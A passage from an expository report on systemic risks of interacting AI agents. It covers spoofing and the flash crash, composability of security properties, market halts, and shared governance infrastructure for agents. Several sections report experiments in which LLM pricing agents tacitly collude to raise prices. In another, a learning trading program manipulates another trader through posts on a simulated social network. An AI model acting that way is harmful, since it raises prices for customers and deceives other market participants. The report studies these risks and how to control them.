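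Sarao admitted manipulating the market, but his admission does not show how much the manipulation contributed to the crash. The CFTC also reports that he tried to manipulate the market tens of thousands of times over five years. The market crashed like this only once, so spoofing alone is not enough to explain the crash. Manipulation was already illegal, so better enforcement could have dealt with Sarao, but it would not have stopped the programs of a lawful seller and lawful traders from reacting to each other.

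### How secure parts can form an insecure whole

Computer scientists found a similar problem in systems designed to keep secrets. McCullough's *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) examine which security properties still hold after engineers connect two systems. A later report that McCullough co-wrote, *Romulus, A Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), gives an example of a property that no longer holds.

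A system has the property if someone who sees only its public messages can never rule out any sequence of secret messages from outside. System *A* receives and sends secret messages, then publicly announces "stop", followed by "odd" or "even" to describe the total number of secret messages it has received and sent. The announcement reveals nothing about what came in, because *A* may send any number of secret messages of its own. An observer who sees "odd" cannot tell whether *A* received one message and sent none, or received none and sent one.

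System *B* works the same way, except that it waits for *A* to output "stop". When the two are connected, every secret message that one sends goes to the other. If they exchange three messages and receive none from outside, both count three and output "odd". If an outsider also sends one secret message to *A*, *A* counts four and outputs "even", while *B* still outputs "odd". Anyone who sees that the two outputs differ can tell that a secret message came from outside.

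Each system still has the property it had alone, and the leak comes entirely from comparing their answers. This leak reveals very little, but Brackin and colleagues note that engineers can combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

McCullough's remedy was a stricter requirement called restrictiveness. Roughly, a secret input must not change anything that affects the system's later public behaviour. System *B* fails this test on its own, because a secret message just before "stop" changes its answer from "odd" to "even" or the reverse. McCullough proved that if two systems are restrictive, so is their combination. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that a related property, noninterference, still holds when systems are combined without feedback between them, and gave a method of preserving it when there is feedback.

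Ran Canetti took this idea further in 2001 with universal composability, which compares a protocol with an imaginary, perfectly trustworthy service. For a payment protocol, the service might be an honest agent who holds the money until the customer confirms delivery. The protocol passes if no outside program can distinguish the real protocol under attack from the imaginary service with a simulated attacker. The test allows any other programs to run at the same time, so engineers can use the protocol in a larger system as if it were the imaginary service, without proving its security again.

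This guarantee shows that some systems stay secure when combined, even though those in McCullough's example do not. However, two parties who do not trust each other cannot achieve some basic tasks to this standard without outside help, such as a random string that both accept as honestly chosen. The guarantee also covers only what the designers specified in the ideal service, so a composable protocol for sending orders would still faithfully deliver all 50 agents' sell orders in the same minute.

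### Experiments on prices

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues tested whether AI agents produce this kind of harm when they interact. Agents built on the language model DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly set prices for competing products. They knew their own prices, sales and profits, and in most versions of the experiment their rivals' past prices, but they could not send each other messages. The researchers varied how far ahead each agent's instructions told it to look.

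Sellers can keep prices high without an agreement if they care enough about the future. Suppose each seller earns 10 a round when both prices are high and 6 when both are competitive, and can earn 14 once by undercutting the other. After that, both charge the competitive price for good. If a seller values next round's profit at a fraction *δ* of this round's, keeping the price high pays when

10/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 14 + 6*δ*/(1 − *δ*),

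which means that *δ* must be at least 0.5. A less patient seller would undercut.

The agents mostly behaved as this theory predicts:

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more data on rivals' prices than the other | 7% |
| Two patient agents built on models of different sizes | 21% |
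| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Customers pay more even though the agents have made no agreement, and competition law usually prohibits agreements rather than high prices. Partitioning the agents would not help much either, because they influence each other through prices, which customers have to see. Giving one seller less data about its rival did help, because an agent cannot punish a price cut it does not reliably detect.

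Other researchers have obtained the same effect under less favourable conditions. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) started its agents within five cents of the competitive price, and even a small model with 7 billion parameters still colluded. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the wording of the instructions changed the outcome. Both versions told agents to maximise long-run profit, but one warned against undermining profitability and the other mentioned that lower prices can increase sales. Neither told the agents to collude. An owner could therefore raise the whole market's prices by adding a sentence that looks like ordinary business advice.

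The evidence on variety is mixed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that mixing different language models does not reliably disrupt collusion. Keppo and colleagues saw prices fall close to the competitive level when a language model faced a much simpler learning program, but not when it faced a smaller language model, which followed the larger one's lead. These results are compatible if language models tend to understand one another's pricing. In that case, a regulator who wanted variety would have to look at how sellers' goals, data and methods differ, as well as whose model they use.

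### Experiments on herding and shared errors

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a herding experiment that researchers ran on financial professionals and then repeated with language models. The models followed their private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the humans. They joined a cascade, in which traders ignore their own information and copy the crowd, in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the humans. When the researchers told the models to maximise profit, the models began to join profitable cascades, though not readily.

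However, agents can act alike without copying one another. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading situations. They then looked at the part of each decision that the gap between the price and the share's true value did not explain. If these parts were independent, they would cancel out in a large crowd. With *N* agents, a variance of *σ*² for each and an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the crowd's average is

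(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows, but the second does not. In the experiment, *σ*² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so adding agents could remove only about half of the variance. More capable models had more in common, regardless of which companies had made them. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so the link with capability needs testing on more models.

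Ross and colleagues then put language models into a simulated market. When the agents read ordinary mixed commentary, they kept prices closer to the true value than random traders did. When every agent read commentary claiming that the share was worth 25–30% less than it appeared, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of a market of random traders. The commentary also told agents to use the lower value, so part of this error came from agents following instructions. Still, the result shows that similarity among agents can help a market when their information is good and harm it when the information is wrong.

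*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) studies what happens when nobody supplies false information. Wang and Saxena recorded how three models reacted to various price changes and losses, then simulated hundreds of agents that made the same choices. Each agent managed 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. Without agents, a large sale by another trader lowered the price by 2.6%. With 300 agents that behaved like DeepSeek's model, the same sale caused a fall of at least 5% in 94% of runs. These agents tended to sell when they were losing money, which lowered the price and put other agents at a loss. Adding 400 such agents to a simulated crash about the size of the one in 2010 deepened it from 9.2% to 17.3%.

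Agents based on OpenAI's model did not sell in response to prices alone, and they did not make either fall worse. The results for DeepSeek's model also depended on the small sample of answers that Wang and Saxena had collected in each situation. When they resampled these answers, the share of runs with a crash after the large sale ranged from 40% to 100%.

One of their tests shows how a precaution can cause harm when every agent takes it. Many investors use a stop-loss, which automatically sells a share once it has fallen by a set amount. When every simulated agent had a stop-loss at 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each sale triggered others. A rule that instead made agents stop trading at the same loss kept them from deepening the 2010-sized crash. Someone checking a single agent would probably have approved both rules.

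Wang and Saxena also tested a rule that froze an agent's orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall in price. This nearly eliminated the extra damage from the agents. It worked better than a fixed cap would in the example of the 50 traders, because the price partly reflected what all the other agents were doing. An individual limit can protect the whole system if it depends on a signal that everyone can see and that reflects the danger. However, the rule also froze agents when the market was calm. In a calm hour, it froze 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average, and 400 agents based on Google's model 2.4 times.

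Errors can also spread from one agent to the next. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 investor agents, in which optimistic beliefs spread and produced bubbles. Similarly, Ma and colleagues' office agents turned a manager's preference into an approved discount. The survey found no study that recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market. The experiments therefore show that these effects can occur, but not how common they are among real traders.

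Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the Fraunhofer research institute FOKUS in Berlin, imagined AI agents at work in an electricity grid and in social welfare. They describe herding among trading agents and collusion over energy prices in the grid, and "implicit social scoring" in welfare. They built these scenarios from earlier research and did not run the systems, so the scenarios cannot show how likely the harms are.

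Scenarios can also help identify harms that experiments don't measure. Researchers running an experiment on prices measure prices because they have already decided what could go wrong. People who imagine a whole welfare system may think of a different harm, which risk managers can add to their list. Researchers can then test whether it happens.

### When nobody is attacking

Some probabilities are easier to estimate when there is no attacker. Brown and Cox objected to using probabilities in terrorism analysis because terrorists can respond to the estimates. The 50 trading agents do not time their actions to defeat the market's defences. If they react to a common signal in one minute out of a thousand, that frequency can help predict how often they will do so over the next month, as long as the agents and their news sources stay the same.

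Simulation becomes more useful for the same reason. Aldrich and colleagues built a model in which the chance of another flash crash depends on the ratio of high-frequency traders to those who trade on a company's long-term value. A regulator could watch this ratio without having to predict what will start the next crash.

Imperfect defences are also more worthwhile when there is no attacker. In one of Wang and Saxena's tests, a false headline caused a crash in every run when 400 agents all made decisions every four minutes. When the agents' intervals varied between one and ten minutes, their sales were more spread out and only 13% of runs crashed. If a news agency makes one honest mistake, varied timing therefore prevents a crash about 87% of the time. But an attacker could keep trying, and five attempts would have about a 50% chance of causing a crash if they were independent and the agents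 kept believing the headlines.

Risk management is therefore more useful for accidental interactions than for attacks. Risk managers can estimate how often accidental interactions happen, compare partial remedies and choose the one that reduces the expected loss most. But somebody still has to choose what to measure, and the owners would have to repeat any simulation after each important change, since replacing one language model with another could turn a harmless group of traders into one that causes crashes.

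Agents that learn weaken this advantage. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a trading program that learned by trial and error and controlled a language model that posted on a simulated social network. Another trader bought and sold according to the mood of the posts. The program learned to manipulate that trader and increased its profit by about 50%.

An agent like this looks for profitable actions that its limits don't prevent, much as an attacker would. If the owners cap its sales at 0.8 units a minute, it may learn to post gloomy messages that make other agents sell. Estimates of its behaviour made before the cap would be misleading, as the payment company's estimates were after thieves became able to switch accounts. The owners should assume that the agent will eventually find any profitable action they leave open, and should put the important checks where it cannot change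 them.

The usual security response to an attacker, however, is to shut them out. Here the owners want the agent to keep trading, and its posts may be a legitimate part of its work. They need a rule that separates honest opinion from manipulation, which is much harder to write than a limit on sales.

Even an agent that never learns can be part of such a search. Suppose its owner tries ten versions every month and keeps the most profitable. If one version happens to profit from a gap in the rules, the owner is likely to keep it, perhaps without knowing where the extra money came from.

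## Systems with no common authority

The owners of the delivery network could eventually notice the abandoned streets and add the missing rule that at least one agent must serve every street, but somebody would still have to enforce it. The engineers who rebuilt DARPA's helicopter could change its software freely, and Ma and colleagues could send every compensation payment through one check because they had built the whole workflow.

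People in that position can impose a rule, observe whether everyone follows it, revoke the access of anyone who doesn't, and install a repair when something goes wrong. In a system of systems, managerial independence divides these four powers among the owners and leaves some powers with nobody.

### Four powers and many owners

An owner can still impose rules at its own boundary. The payment company could prevent the deadlock by refusing to open a transaction until the shop supplies a reservation number for space in a van. It would not need the shops' agreement, because they cannot take customers' money without the payment company. But if a rival opens transactions without a reservation number, shops that dislike the rule can switch, and the deadlock can return. The payment company also cannot control dealings that bypass it, such as an arrangement between a shop and a courier to skip a street.

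An organisation also cannot observe what happens inside systems it does not control. The payment company can check a shop's promise to close every transaction within five seconds, because it can time how long each one stays open, but it cannot check a promise to test each new version of the shop's agent before using it. Cryptography can help with some claims. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes methods by which an agent can prove that its owner has enough money without revealing the balance. Proving that somebody tested an agent thoroughly is much harder.

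The courier can revoke a shop's access to its own system, but other couriers may keep accepting orders from the same agent, and the shop may return with a new agent under another name. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could identify only about 17,000 people behind its more than 1.5 million agents. With nearly 90 agents for each identified person, banning one agent may achieve very little.

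Revoking an agent's permission can also come too late. In an example from the same report, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during the negotiations. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A manager could cancel the order if the seller were another department, but the seller is a separate company, so the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

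Each agent's owner decides whether to install a repair. Suppose a courier discovers that repeated orders could bring down its system, and writes a repair that makes agents wait longer after each failed attempt. Eight shops each have an agent that sends 25 orders a minute. The courier can handle 300 orders a minute in total and does not limit each shop's orders. Once the courier stops answering, traffic from an unrepaired agent doubles every minute. If no shop installs the repair, total traffic passes 300 orders a minute after about 35 seconds. If six of the eight install it and their agents stay at 25 orders a minute, total traffic passes 300 after about 95 seconds, which delays the collapse by a minute.

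### One failure in three tiers

Reid and colleagues sort groups of AI agents into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, which they negotiate themselves or a marketplace sets. In open environments, agents interact without any common authority, and shared standards are voluntary.

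Attribution, or finding out who caused a harm, shows how the tiers differ. Suppose a customer pays for a parcel that never arrives. The owners cannot tell which agent to repair or exclude until they know which one was at fault.

If a single company owned all the agents, its staff could read every log. They might find that the delivery agent had reported "delivered" when it handed the parcel to a subcontractor. Reid and colleagues recommend that such a company record every action and message, give each running copy of an agent its own identity, and name a person responsible for it. The company can order its staff to do this. Even complete logs may not identify a culprit, because some harms, such as the abandoned streets, arise from many individually reasonable actions.

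When the agents have separate owners under common rules, each owner's log covers only its own systems. The payment company's log contains the message "delivered", while the courier's log contains "handed over", and neither company can see the other's log. The people who run the shared framework can require a common system of identities and make each owner sign its records cryptographically, so that nobody can alter them later without detection. A signature proves what the courier claimed, but not that the parcel arrived. A shop acting alone can ask for such rules or refuse to join without them.

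In an open environment, nobody may have dealt with the courier's agent before. No organisation has the authority to issue identities to all agents, so this one can disappear and come back under a different name. The bookshop can label its own agents, keep records, limit its agent to a narrow job in which strangers can do little damage, or deal mainly with others who follow the same voluntary standards. But nobody can make owners who don't follow those standards identify themselves.

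These tiers are useful because they draw attention to who can act, which a list of safeguards leaves out. Reid and colleagues selected the safeguards from earlier research and current practice without testing them, so the tiers do not show how well the safeguards work.

Few companies had reached the higher tiers by the middle of 2026. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that many organisations had several agents but rarely connected them by design. The main exception was coding tools that start helper agents to work on parts of a task. In customer service, one agent might pass a request to another, but usually only one was active at a time. The consultations covered only some organisations, so they cannot show exactly how rare connected agents were.

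Agents can also meet without anyone planning it. A company might build a help desk for human customers, and some customers might then send their own agents to it. Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a tier through its own decisions about deployment, but they also warn about this kind of help desk, where the customer has in effect made the decision for the company.

### Why owners leave out safeguards

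Owners who could install a safeguard may have no reason to do so. Suppose the bookshop and the grocer could each make their agents wait longer before repeating an order. Over a year, the longer wait would cost the shop that adopts it 3 in lost sales, save it 1 by preventing stoppages, and save the other shop 5. The table shows the bookshop's gain first and the grocer's second.

| | The grocer installs the safeguard | The grocer does not |
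|---|---|---|
| **The bookshop installs the safeguard** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| **The bookshop does not** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the grocer does, the bookshop is better off by 2 without the safeguard. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the grocer installs one, and 0 instead of −2 if the grocer doesn't. The grocer is in the same position, so neither installs one and both get 0, although both would get 3 if both installed one. A better risk analysis would not help here, just as it would not help with the power company that had little reason to pay for protecting the public.

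A contract could make each shop pay more than 2 for leaving out the safeguard. Installing it would then be the better choice for both, but someone would have to detect violations and collect the money.

The shops might also keep their safeguards without a contract if they deal with each other year after year. Suppose each shop keeps its safeguard only as long as the other does. A shop that removes it gains 5 once and nothing afterwards, while a shop that keeps it gains 3 every year. Keeping it is better if the shop values next year's gain at 40% or more of this year's. Patient sellers can keep prices high for the same reason, but everyone can see a price, while the grocer cannot see whether the bookshop has removed a safeguard from its software.

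In a larger group, a contract can benefit its signers even if some owners stay out. Suppose there are six owners, and each safeguard still costs its owner 3 but saves every owner 1. If four owners sign a contract to install it, each of them gains 4 − 3 = 1. The other two gain 4 each without paying anything, so every owner would prefer to be one of them.

AI agents can also overuse a shared resource. Reid and colleagues describe GovSim, a simulation in which groups of language models share a resource such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted the resource quickly, even though a sustainable strategy was available. People have sometimes done better. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation water for generations without a single owner. They succeeded under particular conditions, such as when they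 could monitor use, enforce limits and punish violations in gradual steps.

### Security without a single owner

People can usually bank and shop safely on the Internet, even though nobody owns all of it. This is good evidence that security doesn't need a single authority, and the protection of websites is probably the best example.

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it has to make sure the site is genuine. A certificate authority is an organisation that checks who controls a web address and signs a digital certificate saying so. The browser accepts the certificate only if the authority is on a list of trusted authorities.

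In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued hundreds of false certificates. Somebody used a false certificate for Google's websites to spy on people in Iran. The major browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and the company was bankrupt within a month.

Browser makers have all four powers over certificate authorities without owning any of the authorities they remove. They set the conditions for joining the list of authorities their browsers trust. They can observe compliance because Chrome, Safari and other browsers require authorities to enter new certificates in public logs, where anyone can look for false ones. They revoke trust by changing the list, and they install the change by updating the browser.

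This works because almost everybody reaches websites through a browser, and Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla maintain the lists that most browsers use. These companies also have a common interest, since all of them would lose users' confidence if their browsers accepted websites impersonating banks.

Even so, they cannot remove a large authority as freely as a small one, because many more honest websites depend on it and much of the web could become unreachable. When Google lost confidence in Symantec's certificates in 2017, it took more than a year to phase them out so that websites had time to replace them. The delivery network would face the same difficulty if its least reliable courier carried most of the parcels.

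Coordinated vulnerability disclosure works without a chokepoint of this kind. Patching is fairly simple when a flaw affects one maker's software, but the same flaw may exist in products from many makers. Whoever finds it can tell all of them privately, or ask a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University to do so. The makers prepare their patches in secret and release them on an agreed date.

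In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. An attacker could use it to send visitors to a false site. Engineers from competing companies met at Microsoft in March and released their patches together in July. The details leaked about two weeks after the patches came out.

Nobody could have ordered these companies to cooperate. Each knew that the flaw would become public and that attackers would then target its customers if it had no patch. In the example of the two shops, this is like raising the amount that the safeguard saves its owner from 1 to 4, which makes it worth the cost of 3 whatever the other shop does. The companies also had a common interest in secrecy, because a patch released too early would have revealed the flaw while other companies' customers were still unprotected. The arrangement depended on a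 small group keeping the secret for a few months.

Disclosure works less well for harmful interactions between sound systems. A researcher who found the deadlock would not know which shop to tell, since both agents work as designed and each owner could say that the other should change. Publishing the case of the abandoned streets might embarrass the owners, but it would not give attackers a way to rob their customers, so a deadline would put much less pressure on the owners.

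### Halting a market

Stock exchanges are a harder test because traders compete with one another, keep their programs secret and can cause a crash without breaking any rule. After the flash crash of 2010, US exchanges and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) developed a mechanism called limit up-limit down, which can halt trading in a share without anyone knowing why its price is moving.

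The rule sets a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most shares, the band extends 5% in each direction if the company is large and 10% if it is smaller. If the average is $50 and the band is 5%, no trading venue in the country may trade the share below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the lowest asking price falls to $47.50, trading continues only if buyers accept the offers at that price, or sellers withdraw them, within 15 seconds. Otherwise, all venues stop trading the share for at least five minutes.

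Most of these episodes never lead to a halt. Over 90% end in less than five seconds, according to the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019). The band also moves with the average, so a share can still lose much of its value for good reason, but only in stages.

On Monday 24 August 2015, trading halts added to the trouble. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces SEC staff's summary of their later study of that morning. The futures exchange had paused E-mini trading for the five minutes before the stock market opened at 9:30, because the E-mini's price had fallen by the 5% limit. Many shares then opened late on the New York Stock Exchange. By 9:35 the exchange had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, although people were already trading their shares elsewhere.

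These gaps caused problems for exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and whose own shares trade on an exchange. Professional traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying the fund when it is too cheap and selling it when it is too expensive. To do this, they need to know what the holdings are worth. When trading in dozens of shares was halted, many of these traders offered worse prices or withdrew, and some funds traded more than 40% away from the value of their holdings, according to the fund provider Global X.

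The falling fund prices then set off more halts. The SEC counted 1,278 halts that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, and 1,058 of them affected 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds. Those products averaged more than three halts each, although 80% of all exchange-traded products had none. A market participant quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* said that some five-minute halts were too short for prices to settle, and that trading soon stopped again.

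The halts probably prolonged the disorder rather than starting it. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy traced the halts in funds to a surge in trading and a shortage of traders willing to take the other side. The staff figures in Hedge Fund Alpha fit this explanation. Just after the opening, trading in most groups of funds was more than five times its usual volume, while the number of shares on offer near the current price was down by more than 90%.

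A separate safeguard failed to trigger. The exchanges had set it to halt the entire market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 fell by 7%. The official index fell only 5.2%, because it still used Friday's closing price for every stock that the New York Stock Exchange had not yet opened for trading. A calculation based on actual trades showed a fall of 8%.

The exchanges changed the rules in several steps. One step changed how they set the first band of the day when no shares had traded at the opening. They had used the midpoint between the highest price any buyer offered and the lowest any seller asked. Suppose a fund closed at $40 the day before, and the only offers at the opening are to buy at $20 and to sell at $42. The midpoint is $31. Many funds then had a 20% band in the first 15 minutes, so trades could take place only between $24.80 and $37.20, which ruled out the previous day's reasonable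 price of $40. Since July 2016 the exchanges have used the previous closing price in such cases, as the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) explains. The band in this example would run from $32 to $48.

From November 2017, no venue could resume trading after a halt until the exchange that lists the share had held an auction to find a new price. If buyers and sellers are still too far apart, the exchange extends the auction and gradually widens the range of acceptable prices. In 2019 the SEC made the system permanent. It also approved ending the double-width bands at the opening, because their sudden narrowing at 9:45 had been causing unnecessary halts.

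The evidence suggests that the rule helps. SEC economists found that it reduced brief, extreme price movements compared with the simpler halts that came before it, though the result depended somewhat on their method. Exchanges also had to cancel mistaken trades less often. No day like 24 August 2015 had occurred again by the time of the SEC's decision, so the changes made after that day had not faced the same conditions.

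The exchanges could do all this because every venue has to obey the rule, everyone can see the price, and a regulator can force unwilling venues to comply. They still needed more than two years to correct the faults that appeared in August 2015, and they have kept revising the rule as trading changes. In May 2026, they unanimously proposed temporary price bands for the overnight trading planned on several exchanges, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). They intend to replace these bands once they have collected data.

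The delivery network has no single venue and no regulator. If the payment company halted its service after an unusual surge in orders, customers could not confirm deliveries with their codes. The couriers' vans would return full, leaving no room for the next day's parcels. As with the funds, halting one part of the system would disrupt another part that depended on it.

### Shared infrastructure for AI agents

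Several proposals would give AI agents something like a browser's list of trusted certificate authorities or an exchange's power to stop trading. According to Reid and colleagues, the technical standards for identity were mature by August 2026, but most of the shared institutions did not yet exist.

Identity had progressed furthest. An agent can carry a digital credential that links it to an accountable owner, and other agents can check the credential before dealing with it. But no widely trusted organisation was issuing such credentials to agents in general. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free certificates automatically. However, Let's Encrypt benefited from browsers that already checked certificates and warned users about sites without valid ones. A similar issuer for agents would have much less influence until enough companies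 refused to deal with agents without credentials.

Cancelling a credential was also difficult, because issuers had no reliable way to tell everyone who might check it. Issuers can instead make credentials expire quickly. If a credential lasts a day, a thief can use it for at most a day, but an honest agent that runs for months has to renew it every day.

Payment companies were ahead of everyone else in setting rules for AI agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders authorise an AI agent to buy things for them, and shows the shop and the banks that an agent made the purchase. Visa and the payment company Stripe introduced similar services at about the same time. Card networks already handled every payment on their network and had contracts with everyone involved, so they could add rules for agents without creating a new authority. Their rules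 do not cover what agents do when no payment passes through the network.

Shared logging was less advanced. AIUC-1, a standard for companies that use AI agents, already requires them to record their own agents' actions. To investigate a failure that involves several companies, somebody has to combine these records. Reid and colleagues describe how companies could do this with common identities and signed entries, but give no example of a shared log in use. Companies may be reluctant to take part, because a log that clears one company could show that another was at fault.

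Halting was the furthest from adoption. A marketplace can stop the agents on its own platform, but a harmful instruction or a faulty tool can spread across many platforms, and nobody could stop the agents on all of them at once. Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought the operators together to arrange a joint halt. The operators would have to agree on what triggers a halt and, as the exchanges learned, on how to restart.

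They would also need legal protection. A stock exchange that halts trading follows a rule the SEC has approved. An operator that stopped other companies' agents might have to pay for the business they lost, and it was unclear what law would protect it if the alarm turned out to be false.
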